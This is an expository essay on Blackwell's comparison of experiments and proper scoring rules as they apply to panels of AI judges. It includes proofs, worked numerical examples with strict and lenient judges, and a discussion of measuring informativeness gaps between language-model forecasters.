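# Blackwell informativeness and panels of AI judges: can adding a weak judge make a calibrated assessment worse?

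## The guarantee: why an extra verdict cannot raise the lowest attainable risk

A panel of AI judges is a set of AI models that all assess the same outputs of another model. Each judge gives a verdict on each item, such as pass or fail for a single answer, or A or B for a pair. Developers use these verdicts to compare language models and to train reward models, which score a model's answers during its training. Judges differ a good deal in quality, so developers usually keep only the most accurate few.

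Dropping weak judges, whose verdicts taken alone are little better than chance or worse, is a reasonable policy for someone who only wants to pick winners. For someone who wants a probability that an output is good, the policy conflicts with a result that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. The result implies that an extra judge, however weak, cannot raise the lowest expected loss attainable from the panel's verdicts, provided the loss rewards honest probabilities. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) states the result for AI judges. The theorem is not in doubt, but its premises may not hold in a given practical case. They are easiest to see from the proof.

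### Labels, forecasts and losses

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of several thousand answers are correct. Each answer has a label Y that the evaluator treats as true, with Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for an incorrect one. Labelling takes money or expert time, so the evaluator usually has labels for only some of the answers. The evaluator uses these labelled answers, called the calibration set, to learn how the judges' verdicts map to probabilities, and then forecasts the probability q that each answer is correct.

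Forecasts are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 70% of the items with a forecast of 0.7 are good. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) give the example of a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows that frequency.

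Evaluators use a loss to reward forecasts that are informative as well as calibrated. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the true label, measured in nats. A forecast of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.223 nats if the output is good and 1.609 nats if it is bad. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and label, so the same forecast scores 0.04 or 0.64. Lower is better on both. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets a log loss of 0.693 nats and a Brier score of 0.25 on each item.

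Both losses are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score the algebra takes one line. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² vanishes when q = p, and no forecast can remove the term p(1 − p), which is the variance of the label. For log loss the minimum is also at q = p, and the irreducible part is the entropy h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both rules are strictly proper, which means that the true probability is the only forecast that attains the minimum. There are many other strictly proper rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces their general description from McCarthy, who characterised them for finitely many outcomes in 1956, to the version for general outcome spaces that Gneiting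 and Raftery published in 2007.

For a fixed panel, an item's record is everything the judges reported about it. The best forecast from that record is the probability that Y = 1 among items with the same record, and *optimal calibrated risk* is the expected loss of that forecast. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) gives the general result that, of all forecasts based on a given source of information, the conditional probability has the best expected score, and under a strictly proper rule every other forecast does worse.

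The lowest attainable risk cannot rise when a judge joins, because the evaluator can ignore the new verdict. Every forecast that uses only the old verdicts is still available, and the new verdict can only add to them, so the minimum risk over all available forecasts cannot be higher than before. The longer proofs below also give the size of the gain and the conditions under which it is zero.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

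Blackwell's theorem covers every kind of decision, including forecasting. Blackwell uses *experiment* to mean any source of signals whose distribution depends on an unknown state. For a judge, the state is the label and the signal is the verdict. Two numbers therefore describe a pass-or-fail judge completely, the share of good outputs it passes and the share of bad outputs it passes.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) set out to connect two ways of ranking experiments. The first, from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, ranks them by their usefulness for decisions. An experiment P is more informative than an experiment Q if, for any set of actions and any losses those actions bring in each state, a decision maker with P can attain every combination of expected losses attainable with Q. The second ranking uses only the signals. P is sufficient for Q if someone who sees P's signal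 but not the state can produce a signal that has the same distribution as Q's in every state. Later work calls Q a garbling of P. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, compares garbling to passing a prediction through a noisy channel.

An experiment can be written as a matrix with one row per state and one column per signal, where each entry is the probability of that signal in that state. Q is a garbling of P if Q = PM for some matrix M with non-negative entries and rows that each sum to 1. The entry in row j and column k of M is the probability of turning P's signal j into the new signal k. "Does not look at the state" means that the same M applies in every state.

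By Blackwell's theorem, Q is a garbling of P exactly when every decision maker, with any prior beliefs and any losses, does at least as well with P as with Q. In 1951 Blackwell proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original, for any number of states. He proved the converse only for two states, which is enough when a label is either good or bad. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he reports that Sherman and Stein proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and he gives a new proof that removes that restriction.

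The guarantee about panels needs only the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. If Q is a garbling of P, someone who has P can simulate Q's signal and act as a user of Q would, with the same expected loss in every state. The hard half is the converse, that Q must be a garbling of P if P is at least as good for every decision problem. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves it with a two-player game. The first player assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each combination of signal and state. The second player picks a garbling M of P and tries to keep the expected loss under PM no higher than under Q. If P is at least as good for every decision problem, the second player has a single M that succeeds against every table of losses. With this M, no signal can be more likely under PM than under Q in any state, because the first player could then make PM worse by assigning a loss of 1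 to that signal and state and 0 to all others. The probabilities in each row sum to 1, so if none is higher under PM, all are equal and PM = Q.

Philosophers reached a result closely related to the easy half by asking a different question. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Torsell (2024) sets out the argument in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. An agent must choose among several acts and may first make a free observation. Observing first lets the agent choose the best act for each outcome of the observation, instead of one act for all of them. A sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, so expected utility cannot fall. It rises unless the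 same act is best whatever the outcome.

Good's proof concerns whether to gather new evidence, while Ayer had asked about evidence already in hand. Good replied that looking up one's own records is itself an observation, so the argument covers it as long as looking them up takes little effort. An evaluator's file of already collected panel verdicts is such a record. Torsell lists several people who had the inequality before Good, among them Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and L. J. Savage in 1954.

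### Dropping a judge garbles the panel

Suppose two judges each give a verdict of pass or fail. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, whether the item is good or bad, and their errors are independent. Together they form the following experiment.

| Label | Both pass it | Only the 0.8 judge passes it | Only the 0.6 judge passes it | Both fail it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
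| Bad | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Dropping the 0.6 judge means adding up the columns in which the 0.8 judge gives the same verdict. The good row becomes 0.80 and 0.20 and the bad row 0.20 and 0.80, which are the probabilities for the 0.8 judge alone. The columns are merged in the same way for both labels, so this is a garbling, and it needs no randomness. Dropping a judge is a garbling for any panel size, verdict scale or pattern of dependence between errors, because a judge's verdicts can be deleted without looking at the labels. By Blackwell's theorem, no decision maker with correct probabilities can be better off with the smaller panel.

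This comparison is easily confused with one between the two judges taken separately. The 0.6 judge alone is a garbling of the 0.8 judge alone, because reversing one in three of the stronger judge's verdicts at random gives verdicts that are right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Anyone who can use only one judge should therefore choose the stronger, whatever the purpose. But the weaker judge may still add information to the stronger one's verdict. DeGroot stresses that this kind of ranking depends only on how each expert behaves separately, and that the conclusions can change drastically when their predictions are considered jointly.

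His example has two weather experts, each of whom always forecasts either a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of rain. Both forecast 1/4 with probability 1/16, both forecast 3/4 with probability 9/16, and each of the two ways they can differ has probability 3/16. It rains exactly when they agree. Each expert is perfectly calibrated. For example, when one forecasts 1/4, rain follows with probability (1/16) ÷ (4/16) = 1/4. Each forecast alone leaves considerable uncertainty, but someone who hears both knows for certain whether it will rain.

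### Three proofs for probability scores

Let X be the verdicts of the original panel and Z the verdict of the added judge. Let p be the probability that Y = 1 given X, and let p′ be the probability that Y = 1 given both X and Z. All three proofs rest on the fact that p′, averaged over the possible values of Z given X, equals p. The added verdict can raise or lower the probability, but a forecaster with correct probabilities expects the change to average zero.

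For the Brier score, the optimal calibrated risk of the original panel is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of the label that remains once X is known. The law of total variance splits that quantity into the variance that remains after Z as well, plus the variance of p′ around p. Averaged over all items, this gives

old Brier risk = new Brier risk + E[(p′ − p)²].

By the formula, the reduction in risk equals the mean squared change that the new judge's verdict makes to the best forecast. A mean square cannot be negative, so the new risk is no higher than the old one.

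For log loss, the optimal calibrated risk is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the average uncertainty about the label that remains after the panel has reported. The chain rule for entropy allows two ways of writing the joint uncertainty about the label and the newcomer's verdict:

H(Y | X) + H(Z | X, Y) = H(Z | X) + H(Y | X, Z).

Rearranged, the fall in risk is

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = H(Z | X) − H(Z | X, Y) = I(Y; Z | X).

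The last term, the conditional mutual information between the label and the new verdict given the old ones, is never negative. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about time series forecasting, where under log loss additional variables help only if they raise the mutual information between the outcome and the forecaster's information. The middle expression suggests a practical test. A judge is useful to a panel if knowing the true label helps predict that judge's verdict, even for someone who has already seen all the other verdicts.

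The proof for an arbitrary proper score uses Jensen's inequality, the rule that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Let G(p) be the lowest expected loss attainable when the true probability is p. For any fixed forecast, the expected loss is a straight line in p. G is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave. Since p′ averages to p, the average of G(p′) is at most G(p), which means the extra verdict cannot raise the lowest attainable risk. G(p) is p(1 − p) for the Brier score and the entropy h(p) for log loss.

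Blackwell's own argument is essentially the same. One theorem in his 1951 paper reduces the comparison of experiments to averages of convex functions of the posterior probabilities, and another derives the easy half from the same inequality. DeGroot and Fienberg applied the idea to calibrated forecasters, with scores to maximise instead of losses to minimise. Pruss (2025) shows that the converse also holds, so one experiment is at least as good as another under every proper score if and only if its posterior probabilities are more spread out in this convex sense.

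### The example worked through

The judges in the earlier example have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 and independent errors, and we assume that half of the items are good. With the 0.8 judge alone, the best forecast gives probability 0.8 to that judge's verdict. Its log loss is h(0.8) = 0.500 nats and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160.

The two judges agree on 56% of the items, and their shared verdict is then right with probability 0.48 ÷ 0.56 = 0.857. They disagree on the other 44%, and then the 0.8 judge is right with probability 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 0.727.

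| Situation | Share of items | Probability that the 0.8 judge is right | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judges agree | 0.56 | 0.857 | 0.410 | 0.122 |
| The judges disagree | 0.44 | 0.727 | 0.586 | 0.198 |
| Average over all items | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.487 | 0.156 |

Adding the weak 0.6 judge lowers log loss from 0.500 to 0.487 and the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.156, about 2.6% on either measure. On its own, it would lower the log loss of a coin-flip forecast from 0.693 to 0.673, a reduction of 0.020. About two thirds of that reduction remains when the stronger judge has already reported.

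Adding the judge improves the forecast on average, but not on every item. Out of 100 items, the 0.6 judge is wrong on 40, and the forecast gives the truth less probability than before on each of those and more on the other 60. The theorem guarantees only that, with correct probabilities, the improvements outweigh the losses in expectation.

Adding the 0.6 judge leaves accuracy at 80%. When the two judges agree, the evaluator should accept their shared verdict. When they disagree, it should still side with the 0.8 judge, which is right in 73% of those cases. The best guess on every item is therefore the same as before. In Good's terms, accuracy involves a decision between two acts, "call it good" and "call it bad", and the 0.6 judge never changes which act is best.

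Anyone who selects judges by their effect on accuracy will therefore see no value in the 0.6 judge. Adding a second or third independent judge of accuracy 0.6 would not improve accuracy either, because even three of them together cannot outweigh the 0.8 judge. Four weak judges can overrule the strong one if they are unanimous, which raises accuracy slightly, to 0.805. Log loss improves with each added judge.

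Whether this matters depends on how the evaluator uses the probabilities. Suppose an undetected error costs 1 unit and a human check, which always finds the truth, costs 0.25. With only the 0.8 judge, accepting a verdict has an expected cost of 0.20, which is less than the cost of a check, so the evaluator accepts every verdict. With both judges, the evaluator accepts the items on which they agree, at an expected cost of 0.143 each, and sends the rest to a person at 0.25 each. The average cost falls to 0.19. The weak judge lowers the cost by helping to identify doubtful items, even though it corrects none of the strong judge's verdicts.

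### When the gain is strict, and why independence does not matter

Under a strictly proper score, the lowest attainable risk falls if the new judge's verdict sometimes changes the probability of the label given the other verdicts, and stays the same if it never does. DeGroot and Fienberg state that hearing forecaster A alone is as good as hearing both A and B if the probability of rain given both forecasts always equals the probability given A's alone. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves more generally that adding information always improves the ideal forecast unless it leaves that forecast unchanged.

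None of the proofs assumed that the judges err independently. Li's proposition does assume it, as part of a simplified model of judges, but the inequality holds without that assumption. Dependence between the judges' errors can greatly change the size of the gain. In the constructed cases below, the judges always have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, the labels are balanced, and only the relation between the judges' errors differs.

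| How the 0.6 judge errs | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 0.6 judge on the panel | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| It repeats the 0.8 judge's verdict, reversed at random one time in three | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| Its errors are independent of the 0.8 judge's | 0.487 | 0.156 | 0.80 |
| It is right on every item that the 0.8 judge gets wrong | 0.382 | 0.133 | 0.80 |

In the last case the two judges are never wrong together, so the evaluator can be certain on the 40% of items where they agree. On the remaining 60%, the stronger judge is right two times in three. The log loss is 0.6 × h(2/3) = 0.382, far below the loss for independent errors, and accuracy is still 0.80. A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to what it contributes, because accuracy ignores how sure the forecast is and because the contribution depends on the rest of the panel.

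Independence does matter when *replacing* a judge with a better one. Blackwell proved that exchanging one experiment for a more informative one improves a combination of experiments when the experiments are independent. Without independence, the replacement can make the combination worse. For example, swapping the independent 0.6 judge for an exact copy of the 0.8 judge raises the panel's average accuracy but also raises its log loss from 0.487 back to 0.500.

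### How evaluators combine verdicts in practice

The proofs assume a separate probability for every pattern of verdicts. A calibrator that estimates each of these probabilities is a joint table. With two pass-or-fail judges the table has four entries, but with ten it has 1,024 and with twenty more than a million, so most patterns would have no labelled example. Evaluators usually use a combining rule instead to turn the verdicts into one score, and then a recalibration map, fitted on the calibration set, to turn the score into a probability.

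The standard combining rule here is the one-coin rule, which gives each judge a single accuracy, the same for good and bad items. A judge of accuracy a gets the weight ln(a/(1 − a)), its log-odds. The rule adds the weight for each verdict of "good", subtracts it for each verdict of "bad", and converts the total s to a probability with the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If good and bad items are not equally common, the total also includes the log-odds of the base rate. The weight is ln 4 = 1.386 for the 0.8 judge and ln 1.5 = 0.405 for the 0.6 judge. When both report "good", the total is 1.792 and the probability is 0.857. When the 0.8 judge reports "good" and the 0.6 judge reports "bad", the total is 0.981 and the probability is 0.727.

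These are exactly the probabilities in the worked example, because the errors there are independent and equally common on both labels. Under those conditions, adding log-odds is the same as applying Bayes' rule. When errors are dependent, adding log-odds departs from Bayes' rule because it counts shared evidence more than once.

Each judge's accuracy has to be estimated from labels. In Li's version, a judge with c correct verdicts out of n gets the weight ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). For 60 correct out of 100 this is 0.397, close to the ideal 0.405. For 6 out of 10 it is 0.336, so a judge with the same observed accuracy gets less weight when there is less evidence about it. A missing verdict contributes nothing to the total, and a judge that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote.

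The combined score may be too extreme or off centre. The common recalibration maps differ in which of these faults they can repair. In the table, s is the combined score in log-odds and r = σ(s) is the same score as a probability.

| Recalibration map | New probability | Can it shift the score? | Can it stretch or shrink the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(s/T) | No | Yes, by one factor everywhere |
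| Platt scaling | σ(as + b) | Yes | Yes, by one factor everywhere |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln r + b ln(1 − r) + c) | Yes | Yes, by different factors near 0 and near 1 |
| Isotonic regression | Any step function that never decreases | Yes | Yes, unevenly, and it can merge neighbouring scores |

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T. If a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.881, but only 73% of items with that score are good, a temperature of 2 lowers the forecast to 0.731. But a score of 0 stays at 0 whatever the temperature, so if only 30% of the items that a lenient panel scores at 0 are good, temperature scaling still gives them a forecast of 0.5. Platt scaling corrects this by adding a constant, b = −0.847, since σ(−0.847) = 0.3.

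Beta calibration includes Platt scaling as the special case b = −a, and leaves the score unchanged when a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. Its extra parameter lets it adjust confident "good" verdicts differently from confident "bad" ones. Isotonic regression is the most flexible of the four methods, so it generally needs the most labels.

All four maps use only the combined score, so two patterns of verdicts with the same score get the same probability, even if the items behind them differ. The joint table can give those patterns different probabilities, but it requires more labels.

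### The premises

The proof relies on four assumptions about how an evaluator forms a forecast. If adding a judge makes an assessment worse in expectation, at least one of those assumptions has failed.

1. The forecast equals the true probability of the label given the joint record of verdicts. The guarantee covers this forecast and no other. Suppose the evaluator adds the 0.6 judge but treats it as having an accuracy of 0.9. The log loss is then 0.723, against 0.500 without the newcomer and 0.693 for answering 0.5 every time. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that any proper score splits into a part for miscalibration and a part for how informative the forecasts are. Of the 0.723 nats here, 0.487 is the same irreducible risk as before, and the other 0.236 comes purely from forecasts that do not match frequencies. Miscalibration need not be fatal. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor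 More Informative than Another?*, describe a slightly miscalibrated rain forecaster who serves every decision maker at least as well as a perfectly calibrated one who always answers 50%. But they also note that Blackwell's order does not extend to miscalibrated predictors, so there is no general promise to fall back on.

2. The evaluator knows that probability. In the worked example the accuracies were given. A real evaluator estimates them from a calibration set, and each additional judge brings additional quantities to estimate. The theorem puts no limit on the loss that estimation error can cause.

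3. The record preserves each judge's verdict. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, discusses the general problem under the name of grouping loss, the gap between the information that is available and the information that the calibrated score actually uses. A plain vote count is enough to produce it. If the evaluator of the worked example stores only how many of the two judges passed an item, a split vote no longer reveals which judge was on which side, and the best forecast for it is 0.5. Even with perfect calibration, log loss is then 0.535 and the Brier score 0.179. Both are worse than the 0.8 judge achieves alone.

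4. The items under assessment come from the same population as the items behind the probabilities. If the 0.6 judge turns out to be right only 40% of the time on the new items, while the evaluator goes on using the old probabilities, the log loss of the pair is 0.540 and the strong judge would have done better alone, at 0.500.

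## A strict judge and a lenient judge: when neither is more informative

Blackwell's order always ranks a panel at least as high as any smaller version of itself, but the order is only *partial*. For many pairs of single judges, it ranks neither above the other, because each judge is better for some decisions.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are good. A lenient judge passes 95% of the good outputs and 50% of the bad ones. A strict judge passes 50% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones.

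| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good outputs passed | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Share of bad outputs passed | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Probability that an output is good after a pass | 0.655 | 0.909 |
| Probability that an output is good after a fail | 0.091 | 0.345 |
| Accuracy | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Log loss | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Brier score | 0.187 | 0.187 |

The two judges have the same error rates, but swapped between good and bad outputs. The lenient judge errs mostly on bad outputs and the strict judge mostly on good ones, so every average in the table is the same for both.

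To see that neither is a garbling of the other, suppose someone has only the strict judge's verdicts and wants to imitate the lenient judge. They can choose the probability a of reporting "pass" after a strict pass, and the probability b of reporting "pass" after a strict fail. To match the lenient judge on good and on bad outputs they need

0.50a + 0.50b = 0.95 and 0.05a + 0.95b = 0.50.

The only solution is a = 1.45 and b = 0.45, but a probability can't exceed 1. The lenient judge's verdicts can't be used to imitate the strict judge either, because that would require a = 0.55 and b = −0.45, and a probability can't be negative. By Blackwell's theorem, each judge is therefore better than the other for at least one decision.

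### Which decisions each judge improves

Suppose a developer gains 1 unit from releasing a good output, loses 9 units from releasing a bad one, and gets nothing from withholding an output. Release is then worthwhile only if the probability that the output is good is above 0.9. After a pass from the strict judge, that probability is 0.909, just above the threshold. After a pass from the lenient judge, it is 0.655, so a developer with only that judge withholds everything.

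Out of 1,000 good and 1,000 bad outputs, the strict judge passes 500 good and 50 bad. Releasing the outputs it passes gains a net 500 − 450 = 50 units. The lenient judge passes 950 good and 500 bad, and releasing those would lose 3,550 units. The lenient judge's verdicts never change the developer's decision, so they are worth nothing for this purpose.

With the payoffs reversed, the developer releases by default, gains 1 unit from discarding a bad output and loses 9 from discarding a good one. Discarding is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of "good" is below 0.1. A fail from the lenient judge lowers that probability to 0.091, so the developer discards the output. The lenient judge fails 500 bad outputs and 50 good ones, for the same net gain of 50 units. A fail from the strict judge lowers the probability only to 0.345, so the strict judge now never changes the developer's decision.

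For this pair, the strict judge is more useful if the confidence required for release is higher than the base rate (the share of outputs that are good), and the lenient judge is more useful if it is lower. The two judges tie when the required confidence equals the base rate, and when it is very high or very low, neither judge's verdict changes the decision. The choice between them therefore depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is, and an evaluator who supplies probabilities to many users may know neither.

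With a panel of both judges, there is no need to choose between them. If their errors are independent, an output is good with probability 0.95 when both pass it and 0.05 when both fail it. The net gain is then 250 units under either set of costs, compared with 50 for the better single judge.

### A quick test for two pass-or-fail judges

Two judges with crossed error rates can still be comparable. Weber (2009), in *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments*, uses two likelihood ratios to describe a pass-or-fail test. For a judge, the first is how many times more likely it is to pass a good output than a bad one, and the second is how many times more likely it is to fail a bad output than a good one. The strict judge has ratios of 10 and 1.9, and the lenient judge has 1.9 and 10.

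These two ratios determine whether one pass-or-fail judge is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense. Randomly relabelling a judge's verdicts cannot raise either ratio, and a little algebra shows that it can reproduce the error rates of any other pass-or-fail judge whose ratios are both no higher. The strict and lenient judges each have the higher value on one ratio, so relabelling cannot turn either judge into the other.

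One test can rank above another in Blackwell's order without being better on both kinds of error, though Weber concludes otherwise. In his example, one test for a disease detects 70% of cases and gives a false alarm for 45% of healthy patients, while a second detects 60% and gives a false alarm for 20%. Weber calls the tests incomparable because each is better on one kind of error. But a doctor with the second test could report "positive" 95% of the time after a positive result and 32.5% of the time after a negative one. That reproduces the first test exactly: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.325 = 0.70 for the sick, and 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.325 = 0.45 for the healthy. The second test is therefore at least as good for every decision, even though it misses more cases as it stands. Similarly, a judge that passes fewer good outputs than another may still be more informative.

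### Why the most accurate judges need not form the best panel

The most accurate individual judges may not form the best panel, even if the judges err independently. The information theorist Thomas Cover made this point in the title of a 1974 note, *The Best Two Independent Measurements are Not the Two Best*. He and Jan Van Campenhout published a follow-up in 1977 on which orderings of measurements are possible.

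For example, we can compare the strict judge with a balanced judge that is right 75% of the time on both good and bad outputs. We assume that several judges of each kind are available and that all their errors are independent.

| Judges used | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|
| One balanced judge | 0.750 |
| One strict judge | 0.725 |
| Two balanced judges | 0.750 |
| One balanced and one strict judge | 0.794 |
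| Two strict judges | 0.826 |

The balanced judge is the best single judge, but the best pair is two strict judges. Adding a second balanced judge does not improve accuracy, because when the two disagree the evaluator has no reason to prefer either verdict. Two strict judges do better because a pass from either one is strong evidence. An evaluator who accepts every output that at least one of them passes will accept 75% of the good outputs and fewer than 10% of the bad ones.

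Ranking judges by log loss instead of accuracy does not remove the problem. If the balanced judge has an accuracy of 0.762, its log loss alone is 0.549, slightly better than the strict judge's 0.551. But two strict judges together have a log loss of 0.439, slightly better than the 0.443 for two balanced judges. The margins are small here, but the reversal shows that no score of individual judges can be relied on to pick the best panel.

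Dependence between errors adds a second difficulty. Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, hold two experts' individual reliability fixed and vary only how their signals are related. They prove that one arrangement is always the worst in Blackwell's order, and that independent experts are always worse than some arrangement with more frequent disagreement. Kontoyiannis and Lucena, in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, likewise find that two correlated noisy observations of a signal often give more information about it than two independent ones.

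The strict and lenient judges show how large the effect can be. The last column gives the net gain from releasing outputs at the 90% bar, for the same 1,000 good and 1,000 bad outputs.

| How the two judges' verdicts relate | Share of items on which they disagree | Probability of "good" if both pass | Log loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lenient judge passes everything the strict judge passes | 0.45 | 0.909 | 0.479 | 50 |
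| Their errors are independent | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.446 | 250 |
| They disagree as often as their pass rates allow | 0.55 | 1.000 | 0.381 | 450 |

The top row is the worst arrangement for this pair, and could arise if both judges were the same model with two cut-offs for a pass. Even then, the pair has a much lower log loss than either judge alone. In the bottom row, the judges never pass the same bad output or fail the same good one, so they are always right when they agree. Accuracy is 0.725 in every row, the same as for either judge alone.

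Cheng and Börgers acknowledge that some of the arrangements they study may not be available in practice. An evaluator can choose among existing judges but cannot control how their errors relate. Frequent disagreement is not in itself a reason to drop a judge, but it is useful only if it makes agreement more trustworthy or if the way the judges disagree is informative. A judge that answers at random, for example, disagrees often but adds no information.

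*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives the exact condition under which one judge is better than another whatever else is on the panel. The condition, called "reveal-or-refine", is that each verdict of the better judge either settles the label with certainty or determines the other judge's verdict.

A judge that grades outputs from 1 to 10 meets this condition against a pass-or-fail verdict computed from its own grade, because the grade determines the verdict. A panel also meets it against any subset of its judges, so adding a judge remains safe whatever other evidence the evaluator holds. But one AI model will rarely meet it against another, because their verdicts are seldom certain and one model's verdict does not usually determine the other's. Even the 0.8 judge fails the condition against an independent 0.6 judge, so replacing the weaker judge with the stronger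 one can make a panel worse.

### Measuring the order on data

Two sources of forecasts can have the same Brier score and still differ greatly in usefulness. This matters because an evaluator usually has forecasts and labels, not known error rates, and the obvious way to compare sources is then by their Brier scores. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perfectly calibrated systems that classify medical images. In a third of cases, System A reports either a 0% or a 100% chance that the image is positive, equally often, and it reports 50% in the rest. System B always reports either 21% or 79%, equally often. Both have a Brier score of 0.167.

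If a doctor should intervene whenever the probability exceeds 25%, system A is worth more, 0.292 against 0.269 on the paper's scale. If the threshold is 50%, system B is worth more, 0.144 against 0.083. A has the lower log loss, 0.462 against 0.516, but that doesn't make it better in general. When neither system dominates, two proper scores can rank them differently because each score gives different weight to different decisions.

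#### The informativeness gap

Feng and colleagues define the *informativeness gap* of forecaster μ over forecaster ν as the largest advantage in expected payoff that μ's forecasts can give over ν's in any decision problem. To make the numbers comparable, they consider only problems in which the outcome changes the payoff of each action by at most 1. They also assume that users take each forecast at face value, so the measure applies to miscalibrated forecasters too.

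Each pair of forecasters has two gaps, one in each direction. If both are calibrated and the gap of μ over ν is zero, then ν is at least as informative as μ in Blackwell's sense. If both gaps are positive, neither dominates the other.

The gap is defined over infinitely many decision problems, but for calibrated forecasters it is short to calculate. Let S(t) be the average of max(t − p, 0) over a forecaster's predictions p, which is how far they fall below a threshold t on average, counting predictions above t as zero. The gap of μ over ν is twice the largest amount by which S for μ exceeds S for ν at any threshold. For the strict judge over the lenient one, this difference is largest at t = 0.655, where S is 0.225 for the strict judge and 0.155 for the lenient judge, so the gap is 0.14. By symmetry, the lenient judge has the same gap over the strict judge, at t = 0.345. For miscalibrated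 forecasters, the formula adds to S(t) the sum of p − Y over all predictions up to t, divided by the total number of predictions.

The measure was tested on four language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models forecast ten kinds of event concerning rain or the price of Bitcoin, which gave 60 pairs of forecasters. Few pairs could be ranked exactly, with a gap of zero in one direction. But the smaller gap was at most about 0.05 in more than 80% of pairs, and nearly all pairs could be ranked approximately at a tolerance of 0.1. In nearly 60% of pairs, the smaller gap was within that tolerance and the larger gap was above it, so one forecaster was clearly more informative.

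One pair resembled the strict and lenient judges. In forecasting rain on a single day, Gemini had a better Brier score than Qwen (0.232 against 0.252), but Qwen had a slightly lower calibration error. Qwen was more useful at low thresholds and Gemini at high ones, with the curves crossing near 0.5. Gemini's largest advantage was 0.215 and Qwen's was 0.082. Someone who must pick one model for unknown users has some reason to pick Gemini, but a user with a low threshold would be better off with Qwen.

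These results suggest that approximate rankings may be common among language models, although they cover only four models and two subjects. The rarity of exact rankings is weak evidence that the models have no true ranking, because the gap is a maximum over many thresholds, and in a finite sample chance alone will usually make it positive in both directions. Feng and colleagues show that the number of labelled forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

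Because users take the forecasts at face value, the gap reflects both how informative the forecasts are and how well calibrated they are. In the rain example, both models had very large calibration errors, about 0.36. Someone choosing judges for a panel who plans to recalibrate their forecasts would want to know how the models compare after recalibration, which the raw gap does not show.

Recalibration can make forecasts worse on this measure. The authors fitted six standard methods on 45% of the data and tested them on the rest. In nearly half of the cases, the original forecasts were better than the temperature-scaled ones by more than 0.05 on at least one decision problem. Penalizing the gap during fitting reduced this harm.

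#### Testing for a mean-preserving spread

Hegeman and colleagues recalibrate first to separate what people know from how they express it. In their experiment, published in November 2026, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They did this before and after practising with a classifier that was 94% accurate. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its classifications.

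Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with the calibration part of its Brier score falling from 0.063 to 0.041. The participants might have learned which cells are hard to classify, which would make their judgments more informative, or they might have moved all their answers uniformly towards 50%, which would not.

To tell these apart, the researchers fitted a recalibration map for each participant in each phase, using the same formula as Platt scaling. The map undoes any uniform change in log-odds, so a participant who had only become more cautious would show no gain after recalibration. They then checked whether the later judgments were a *mean-preserving spread* of the earlier ones, with the same average but more dispersion. For calibrated probabilities of a yes-or-no event, this is equivalent to being more informative in Blackwell's sense. The check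 compares the curves of S(t), the function used for the informativeness gap, for the earlier and later judgments. The two curves must end at the same height, and the later curve must never be below the earlier one.

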